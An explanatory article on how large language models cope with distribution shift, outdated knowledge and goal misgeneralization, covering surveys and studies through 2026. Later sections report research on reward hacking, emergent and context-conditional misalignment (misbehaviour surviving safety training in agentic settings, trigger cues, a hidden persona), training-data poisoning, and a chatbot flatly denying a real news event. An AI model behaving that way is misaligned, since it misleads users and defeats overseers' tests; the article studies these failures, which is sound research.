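# Robustness of large language models to paradigm and distribution shifts

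## What counts as a shift, and what the 2023 survey asked for

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to follow the words so far. Developers train it on text written up to some date, and its later use can involve newer facts, different users, and tasks that hardly anyone had written about. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A model is robust to a shift to the extent that its answers stay correct despite the shift.

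*Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a survey by ByteDance researchers of the ways language models can fail their users, gives a small example. In June 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT who had scored the most points in NBA history, and it named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. That answer had been correct from 1984 until LeBron James passed him in February 2023, so the error came from a change in the world rather than a fault in the model.

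### Where a model keeps its facts

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each word that came next. Post-training comes next. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, people write good answers to selected prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Labelers then rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

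A model can therefore draw a fact from its weights, where training stored it, or from its input, as when a user pastes in a news report about James's record. The input doesn't change the weights, and when the two conflict, the model doesn't always follow the input. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which one OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, gave the answer in the prompt instead of its memorized one about 85% of the time on two sets of questions. Other models of that period did so much less often.

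Because language models are trained in stages, test data can differ from more than one body of training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of tests for language systems, therefore counts a difference between the evaluation data and either the training or the pretraining data as a shift. Post-training data can cover topics quite unevenly. Liu and colleagues found that in one such dataset, published by the AI company Anthropic, violence came up very often while child abuse and self-harm appeared only marginally.

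### Covariate shift, concept shift and new tasks

Write *x* for an input and *y* for the right answer to it. The joint distribution of the two splits into a product:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*)

The first factor, P(*x*), is how often each input comes up. The second, P(*y* | *x*), is which answer is right for a given input, expressed as a probability because some questions have several acceptable answers and people who label data make mistakes. Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*) while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same, as when people ask different questions but the answer to each question doesn't change. Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a revised treatment protocol, after which the same patient features lead to a different outcome. Work on change over time often calls this "concept drift",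 which *Drift Happens* (2026) explains as identical inputs having different labels at different times.

Some definitions of concept shift also require P(*x*) to stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) drops that condition, which seems sensible because the questions and the answers can change together.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about topic A correctly and 50% of questions about topic B, and its developers test it on a mix of 80% A and 20% B. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If the mix changes to 40% A and 60% B, its accuracy falls to 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%, even though the model is exactly as good at each topic as before. If instead the mix stays the same but a tenth of the model's right answers on each topic go out of date, its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 82% = 73.8%.

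| Situation | Mix, A/B | Right on A | Right on B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 80/20 | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Covariate shift | 40/60 | 90% | 50% | 66% |
| Concept shift | 80/20 | 81% | 45% | 73.8% |
| Both at once | 40/60 | 81% | 45% | 59.4% |

In this example the covariate shift does more damage but is much easier to notice. A developer who looks through the incoming questions can see topic B growing and, knowing the two success rates, can work out the 66% without marking any new answers, provided the new questions about B are no harder than the old ones. The expired answers can't be detected from the questions, so someone has to find out what the right answers are now. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, calls concept drift perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because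 P(*y* | *x*) is what such a model tries to estimate.

The kind of shift depends partly on what counts as the input. The answer to "Who has scored the most points in NBA history?" changed in February 2023. Adding a date, as in "Who had scored the most points in NBA history by January 2023?", fixes the answer and removes the concept shift, but the model then keeps receiving questions about dates that its training never covered. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* makes the general point that a change in a hidden variable can produce the same statistical pattern as a change in the underlying mechanism, although the two need different remedies. For a language model, the unstated date is one such hidden variable.

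The split into covariate and concept shift also has a problem with inputs that never occurred in training. The usual measure of concept shift averages the gap between the old right answer and the new one over inputs. But an input with no counterpart in the old data has no old right answer. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that one may then fill in any value, so the average is arbitrary and cannot be estimated from samples. They instead pair old inputs with new ones by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Most pairs are then close neighbours, and the right answers can be compared within each pair. Using this measure, they show that a model's error in the new setting is at most its error in the old setting, plus one constant times the covariate shift, plus another constant times the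 concept shift. The constants depend on how sharply the model's output and the penalty for a mistake can change. They tested the method on enzyme prediction and two collections of images, not on a language model.

Tamang and colleagues handle the same difficulty by classifying such cases as concept shift, as when a program that sorts pictures into dogs and cats is given a picture of a fox. This works well enough for a program with a fixed list of labels, but less well for language models. When someone asks for code in a programming language invented after training, there was no earlier answer to go out of date. It is cleaner to call this a new task and treat it separately. The questions are then whether old skills carry over and, when they do, whether the model still pursues the intended goal (if it does not, researchers call this goal misgeneralization).

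It can be hard to tell whether a task is new to a model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* that general robustness tests face data leakage, because pretraining covers so much text that it may already include the test material.

### Four robustness problems

Liu and colleagues divide trustworthiness into seven categories and 29 sub-categories. Robustness is the last category and has four parts: prompt attacks, paradigm and distribution shifts, interventional effects, and poisoning attacks.

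A prompt attack tampers with the input at the moment of use. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, an attack replaces the pair (*x*, *y*) with (*x* + δ, *y*), a disturbed input with the same right answer, whereas in a natural shift the whole distribution P(*x*, *y*) differs between training and use. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. As an example of a prompt attack, Liu and colleagues show GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, classifying a sentence about a school lunch as reasonable, and then as unreasonable once the sentence was full of typos. If the typos come from real users who type badly, the same change is covariate shift.

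Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data. A small amount may be enough. The survey cites a result in which poisoning 0.01% of a dataset caused CLIP, a model that links images with text, to misclassify test images.

Interventional effects occur when the model itself changes the data, even if nobody is attacking it. Suppose a model serves one group of users badly because it had little training data from them. They use it less, so the next round of training has even less of their data, and the model serves them even worse. This is still a distribution shift, but the developer caused it by releasing the model.

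### The passage on shifts

Liu and colleagues discuss shifts themselves in three short paragraphs and the NBA example. They first note that the facts behind a model's training data keep changing, so the answer to a question such as who is the richest person in the world may need updating over time or even in real time. Local content policies also change. A post about, say, LGBTQ-related identities might pass moderation at one time and fail later because it contains a term that has since become offensive. In both cases the input stays the same but the right answer changes, so every example they spell out here is a concept shift, though the heading is broader.

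The heading also contains the word "paradigm", which Liu and colleagues never define. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), a catalogue entry on the survey, lists the heading without explaining it either. Judging by the survey's examples, the word means changed concepts and policies. It has a much larger meaning in the history of science, where a paradigm shift replaces a whole framework of ideas, as when general relativity displaced Newton's account of gravity. To test whether AI could make a shift of that kind, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as The Free Press Journal reported in *It's Soon* (October 2026). Liu and colleagues want only a model that keeps up with changes other people have already made.

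Their third paragraph warns that a model may pass careful checks on static data and still treat groups unequally once it is in use, so that the checks create "a false sense of security before deployment". They cite four works for this. One of them, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022), used about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. Chen, Raab and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from ten features, such as age, occupation and education. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which holds when a classifier gives the favourable prediction to the same share of each group, here women and men. When they reused classifiers trained on a state's 2014 data, unchanged, on the same state's 2018 data, accuracy could fall and the gap in favourable predictions between women and men could widen.

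Chen and colleagues also tested which part of the data had changed. Between states, it was mostly the features. Within a state over time, it was mostly the share of people earning more than $50,000. This is called label shift, in which P(*y*) changes while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. By Bayes' rule, P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*) / P(*x*), so when more people earn above $50,000, someone with the same age, job and education generally becomes more likely to as well. For a program that predicts income from those features, that amounts to a concept shift. The study supports the warning well for the simple linear classifiers it tested, but extending the result to language models is an argument by analogy.

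From all this Liu and colleagues draw three requests.

1. Detect major shifts "in the training knowledge base". Taken literally this is odd, since the training data stop moving once training ends. The sensible reading is that someone should notice when the world has moved away from them.
2. Develop mechanisms "to acknowledge the lag".
3. Develop effective and efficient strategies for updating models.

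The second request is easiest to understand through an example from the survey's discussion of miscalibration, the mismatch between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right. In June 2023, ChatGPT was asked how many times Argentina had won the football World Cup. It answered that Argentina had won two, and when asked whether it was sure, it replied that it was certain. Argentina had won a third in December 2022. If ChatGPT had mentioned that there might have been later tournaments, its answer would still have been outdated, but the user would have known to check. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of robustness to unfamiliar data accepts either the new right answer or an admission of not knowing.

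None of the three requests comes with a test or a threshold, and Liu and colleagues did not measure the problem themselves. They ran experiments on eight of their 29 sub-categories, but not on paradigm and distribution shifts. For robustness they tested only typos, asking a thousand questions with and without spelling mistakes and checking whether the answers agreed. Two related experiments, on hallucination (the invention of false content) and on confidence, could not detect outdated knowledge because the first put the necessary facts into the prompt and the second used questions about gender stereotypes. Their own evidence on outdated facts consists of a few conversations with ChatGPT, which show that the failure happens but not how often, or how often the model admitted that its information might be old.

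## Skills and goals outside the training distribution

A model can fail in an unfamiliar setting because it lacks the skills the setting requires, or because it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) demonstrates both failures in one agent, a program that moves through a simulated 3D landscape. In training, the agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which a partner bot always showed it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before but followed the new partner. The second failure was worse than the first because the agent lost points, whereas an agent that stood still would have scored about zero.

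### Prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied loss of skill under covariate shift in real use in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used WildChat, a collection of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They sorted the English prompts by month, by user group (how early people joined and how much they wrote) and by place. They then built 192 pairs, with training prompts from one part of the data and test prompts from another, such as Tokyo and California.

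Seegmiller and Preum then fine-tuned three small open models, training them a little further on example prompts and answers. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. Fine-tuning each model separately on 27 training sets gave 81 fine-tuned models. For each pair, they also fine-tuned an "oracle", the same base model trained on data from the target setting. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose between the fine-tuned model's answers and the oracle's on 100 test prompts.

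The models lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This figure measures how often their answers were worse than the oracle's, not how far accuracy fell. A model whose answers are all slightly worse than the oracle's would lose every comparison and might still be useful.

| Training and test prompts differ by | Lost to the oracle | Won | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
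| User group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The 73% combines two very different results. About 16% of the comparisons across months were ties, so two equally good models would each have lost about 42%, close to the actual 44%. Across user groups and places, the models won almost no comparisons. Part of this difference comes from how the oracles were trained. The oracle for a given month trained on all the data up to that month, including the months used to train the model it was compared with. The oracle for a user group trained on prompts from the same pool of people who wrote the test prompts, and Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users tend to reuse a single template. They kept test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but near-copies may have remained, which could explain some of the gap.

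The last column gives the MAUVE score, which is near 1 when two sets of text are alike (random splits of WildChat scored 0.96) and near 0 when they differ greatly. Across months, prompts drifted further apart as the time lag grew, and losses tended to grow too. But prompts were the most similar of the three rows across user groups, where models lost about twice as often as they did across months. A developer who monitors only the distance between old and new prompts could therefore badly misjudge how much a shift hurts performance. The findings apply most directly to a small model that a company tunes for one set of customers. Large general-purpose models train on much more varied prompts, and Seegmiller and Preum didn't test one.

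### Programming in rare languages

Writing code in a language that a model has hardly seen is closer to a new task. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems and asked five models to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which are deliberately strange. Brainfuck has eight commands that work on a tape of memory cells. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. In May 2026, GitHub had about 685,000 repositories tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. The models received each language's full documentation, and a solution counted only if it passed all six tests.

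On the *EsoLang-Bench* website in March 2026, Sharma and Chopra reported scores of about 90% in Python and 3.8% in esoteric languages. They took this as a sign that models rely on memorized training data rather than reasoning about programs. In their May version, the best models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language. Three worked examples in the prompt added only 0.8 percentage points. Brainfuck programs often ran but did the wrong thing, while nearly all Whitespace programs failed before they could start. These languages are awkward as well as rare, so the scores reflect both difficulties.

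A month later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models edit files, run their programs as often as they liked and submit each solution up to three times. They left out the language Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. GPT-5.4, which had scored at most 11.2% in any of the languages, now solved 99.7% of the problems.

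| Agent | Four rare languages | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

SWE-bench Verified, in the last column, is a widely used test on real problems in Python projects. Its scores span 6.6 points, compared with 88.4 for the rare languages, so models that score similarly on familiar material can differ greatly in how well they adapt.

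In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, a language laid out on a two-dimensional grid, the two best agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, Opus went from solving 64 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 12 when given written advice to use generators, but solved 64 when given a small library of ready-made Python parts. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 with the same library.

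These results supersede the conclusion from March. GPT-5.4 could already do the programming, and much of its success came from turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. But it needed an interpreter that showed it what each attempt did. Many new tasks have no such check. For example, someone who asks how a new law applies to their lease may not find out for months whether the answer was right.

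### Whether one test predicts another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that does well on one out-of-distribution test also does well on others. They fine-tuned two families of open models, with 2.7 to 32 billion weights, on one dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the models' accuracy on seven other datasets at many points during training.

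Simply comparing the scores would mislead, because a model that gets better on its own dataset usually gets better elsewhere too. Boglioni and colleagues therefore predicted each outside score from the home score and kept the remainder:

e = s(outside) − f(s(home))

Here *s* is accuracy and *f* is a curve fitted to the training run. A positive *e* means the model did better on the out-of-distribution test than its in-distribution score would suggest. They then checked whether the values of *e* for two out-of-distribution tests were correlated.

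The study found no consistent correlation between scores on different tests. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and the correlation wasn't stronger in larger models. A single model's scores could also vary widely. OPT-30B, fine-tuned on one dataset, got 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. The study covers one task and fairly small models, so newer models may behave differently. Still, its results don't support the idea of a general robustness that one well-chosen test could measure, and a developer would do better to run several tests close to the expected use.

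### Goal misgeneralization

All the tests so far measure whether a model can still perform its task. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that could still perform their task but did something else. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent gets a low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

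Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, though it still picked up many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%, a difference that may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

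When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it.

They also give a formal test for goal misgeneralization. For a path τ that an agent takes, p_agt(τ) is how likely the path would be if it came from some agent pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) is how likely it would be if it came from a "device", a program that follows a policy without optimizing anything. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average, so the wrong behaviour has to look goal-directed.

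Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning. In their version, the model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training or a better prompt would make it perform well, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. They don't require the model to represent that goal internally or to "desire" anything.

In one example, researchers gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the model evaluated expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, by first asking for the value of each unknown. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it still asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the right answer after the user replied.

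### When the answer was always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a setup similar to CoinRun for language models. They turned math word problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,266 of these questions. In one version of the training set, the right answer was always option A. A control version had the same questions with the options shuffled. The reward was accurate in both versions because only correct answers were rewarded.

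The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After the control training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% correctly and chose A 33% of the time. After the biased training, it answered about 26% correctly, roughly the rate expected from guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. For Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 82% to 31% and the share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept their accuracy, but size alone didn't determine which models were susceptible.

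The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, so Mishra and colleagues could check whether they could still do the mathematics, and often they could. In one output, the reasoning rejected option A, but the model then chose A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a program that compared the final number in the reasoning with the right answer found such mismatches on 19% of the questions, while another language model, acting as judge, found them on 66%. These estimates differ too much to establish the true rate, but after control training they fell to 0% and 6%, respectively.

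The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after the biased training and 27% after the control training. Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. Some recovered well on the mathematics, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. A developer who retested only the mathematics could easily miss this problem.

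### Good behaviour that depends on context

Safety training can similarly fail to carry over to new settings. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied models that had learned to get high scores by exploiting flaws in their training tasks, and had then begun to misbehave more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports that in that study, further safety training on chat-like prompts reduced the misbehaviour to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

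Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same effect in smaller experiments. Earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user could also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. One proposed fix is to mix the bad data with ordinary helpful conversations. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 20% insecure code and asked it eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%.

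A cue unrelated to code also triggered misaligned answers. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user who was bored on a road trip.

Further training on good examples worked better than dilution. When models were trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, the rate with the coding instruction was only 0.41%, though that was still about ten times the rate without it. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the unwanted behaviour seem appropriate, in the hope that the model won't show it when the instruction is absent. In one test, the training data included answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When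 roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction, but instructing them never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates. A developer who didn't know about the bad training data would be unlikely to try that prompt, and so might be falsely reassured by clean test results, as Liu and colleagues warned.

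Altering 2% of levels helped a great deal in CoinRun, while 80% harmless data did not remove the problem here. The altered levels probably helped because they directly contradicted the wrong rule, since an agent that ran past the coin to the end got nothing. The helpful conversations looked nothing like the coding examples, so they did little to contradict the bad behaviour in that context. If this is right, adding varied data helps mainly when it separates the intended goal from its proxies.

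### Goals or habits

Not all of these cases are goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it, which is wrong behaviour that arises despite correct feedback. Insecure code sets a bad example and exploitable tasks reward the wrong behaviour, so the misbehaviour they cause starts with faulty training. The later safety training fits the definition better. Its feedback may well have been correct, but it covered only chat, so a model could satisfy it by behaving well in chat alone.

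The option-A models did receive correct feedback, and their reasoning suggests that at least some kept the necessary skill. It is less clear that they had a goal. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task that the model performs almost perfectly, and always choosing A is trivial. By Langosco and colleagues' test, a model that does so would probably count as a device. Mishra and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization, but "habit" seems a better word. When they gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful act and honest work after the biased training, it chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. The CoinRun agent more plausibly had a goal, since it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the end of the level.

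Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learned both a general tendency and tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that the fixes mostly removed the general one. This explanation also doesn't require the models to have a goal. To show that a model had a goal, researchers would need to block its usual route to the bad outcome and see whether it found another. Neither Dubiński's team nor Mishra's tried this.

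A habit such as choosing A causes damage only where that choice happens to be harmful. An agent with a wrong goal can do more harm because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, it can use all its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. One possible agent reports what it believes, and another gives the answer that its trainers would judge to be true. Both agents get the same reward as long as the trainers judge correctly, and they answer differently only once the trainers are wrong. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training would produce the wrong agent, and it doesn't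 apply to methods that also examine the inside of a model.

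## Outdated knowledge and a model's sense of the date

A model that keeps its skills and pursues the intended goal will still give wrong answers once its facts are out of date. Temporal drift, the change over time between the training data and the present, affects vocabulary and subject matter as well as facts, and researchers can measure it directly in text.

### Drift in web text and test scores

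Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, took three large collections of web pages, the longest running from 2013 to 2025. For each year in each collection they trained a separate small model, with 411 million weights, and tested it on every other year. Write L(*s*, *t*) for the loss on text from year *t* of the model trained on year *s*. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Because some years' text is harder to predict whatever the training, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

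ΔL(*s*, *t*) = L(*s*, *t*) − L(*t*, *t*)

As a hypothetical example, if a 2015 model had a loss of 3.1 on text from 2020 and a 2020 model had a loss of 3.0 on the same text, the excess loss would be 0.1.

Excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and it grew faster when a model had to predict text written after its training data than when it had to predict older text. A likely reason is that people keep writing about the past. Text from 2021 still discusses the events of 2015, but nothing from 2015 mentions COVID-19. Users always ask their questions after a model's training has ended, which is the harder case.

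Some of this drift comes from how the pages were collected. When Common Crawl, the organization that gathers the pages, widened its coverage in 2017, the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. So excess loss measures how much the text changed, not how many facts expired.

The date of the questions also affects the scores of large commercial models. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without web access, on two benchmarks whose questions are dated. In SCIDOCA, a model reads a paragraph from a scientific paper with the citations removed and picks the missing works from a list. Both versions did worse on more recent papers. In StreamingQA, which asks about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both did better on more recent articles.

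Neither trend is clear evidence of outdated knowledge. The last StreamingQA article appeared years before GPT-5.6, and the scores may rise because the web covers recent news more fully. The SCIDOCA list contains every work the paper cites, so the task would get harder if newer papers cite more works.

Benchmarks usually pool questions from many years into one score, which can mislead. Suppose a model scores 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% on four successive years of questions. Its pooled score is 67.5%, but it will probably score closer to 75% on next year's questions. Across 19 open models and 12 dated benchmarks, Thomas and colleagues found that predicting next year's score from the latest year alone cut the average error by about a third compared with using the pooled score. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test that adds new problems over time, using the latest month cut it by 45%. Methods that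 accounted for dates also roughly halved how often a developer would choose a model more than two points worse than the best available.

### Current cutoffs

A model's knowledge is already out of date when the model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and the company launched the model about four months later, on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The pages for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* also list both a knowledge cutoff and a release date. For Gemma 4, a smaller open model, Google gives a cutoff of January 2025, while Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the model's documentation to April 2026.

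| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | 2 April 2026 (model card) | 14 months |

The gap between the end of a model's training data and the current date keeps growing while people use the model. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5 before June 2027, more than 16 months after its training data end. Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model in Anthropic's *Models overview*, appears to have the same June 2026 cutoff as Fable 5.1, so its knowledge was about five months out of date by December.

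Developers warn about this in their documentation. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs and says that models may not know about later events. But someone chatting with a model probably hasn't read that page, so the warning has to come up in the conversation.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro (Fortune, 2026). Hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines or social media misinformation might have caused the confusion. Perplexity, an AI search service, was also wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

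Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, rejected that explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center attributed the errors to inconsistent decisions about when to search, and called this a product defect.

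The Tow Center has the better explanation. The cutoff explains why the model's weights contained nothing about the raid, but ChatGPT had a search tool that could have made up for it. Still, one retest can't show exactly what went wrong, because OpenAI may have adjusted the system in those two days, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

Neither explanation accounts for the flat denial. Even without searching, ChatGPT could have replied that its information ended in September 2024. Perplexity did give a date, describing Maduro as still president "as of late 2025". But the date did little good, because Perplexity also told the user that claims of a capture, which were true, probably came from misinformation.

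The evidence on newer models is mostly anecdotal. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026) describes a conversation from that spring in which ChatGPT still disputed Maduro's capture. Asking newer models about the capture no longer tests much, because GPT-6 Astra's training data extend almost four months past the raid. A fair test would use events from after each model's cutoff, ask about them within hours of each event, and repeat each question many times.

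### The year a model states and the year it implies

A model that has today's date could in principle work out that its facts may be old. Developers often supply the date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's messages. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes more than the year a model gives when asked.

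They gave models the words "In [year] there" and looked at which verb was likely to come next. After "In 1960 there", a model favours "was", and after a year well in the future it favours "will". For each year *y*, they added up the probabilities of the past forms "was" and "were", and separately those of "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first *y* for which

p_y(past) < p_y(present or future)

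For 13 models that had not had post-training, the implied year differed from the true training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts dated Wikipedia text, was off by 2.71 years. The implied year seems to come from how years and tenses occur together in pretraining text. Counts of these pairings in the data for OLMo2, an open family of models, implied nearly the same years as the models did.

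The year a model gives when asked directly comes from post-training. Before that stage, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model gave very different years to ten differently worded prompts. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. After fine-tuning on the same conversations with 200 added to every year, it answered 2223.

They then fine-tuned this model with a system prompt giving the current year, and tried every year from 1900 to 2250 in the prompt. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the implied year matched it in only 1.7%. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave.

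Most of those years are far from anything a real user needs, so the 1.7% exaggerates the practical problem. When the prompt gave 2029, the implied year did move to 2029, although a prompt giving 2041 moved it only to 2024. Results for newer models varied a great deal:

| Model | Stated year matched | Implied year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
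| Qwen3.5, 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Editing selected weights in the small OLMo2 model could bring either year close to its target, but each edit left the other year almost unchanged. OLMo2 also seems to compute the two years differently. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues could switch the verb's tense by changing the activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) along a single direction at the point in the text where the year ends. They found no similarly consistent location for the stated year.

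The study didn't test whether the implied year affects factual answers. Its results show that a model can report the date correctly while its choice of verbs still reflects its training data. A correct answer to "What year is it?" therefore doesn't prove that a model will treat its facts as old.

### Stale recall and confabulation

Meta's Llama 2 has a training cutoff of September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff, instead of his successor, Josh Shapiro. This is stale recall, a wrong answer that was correct at some time covered by the training data. When asked who coaches the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it named someone who does not appear in the record of the club's coaches. This is confabulation, because the answer was never correct. A model can make a stale answer true by adding a date, as in "As of September 2022,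 the governor was Tom Wolf", but adding a date does not correct a confabulated answer.

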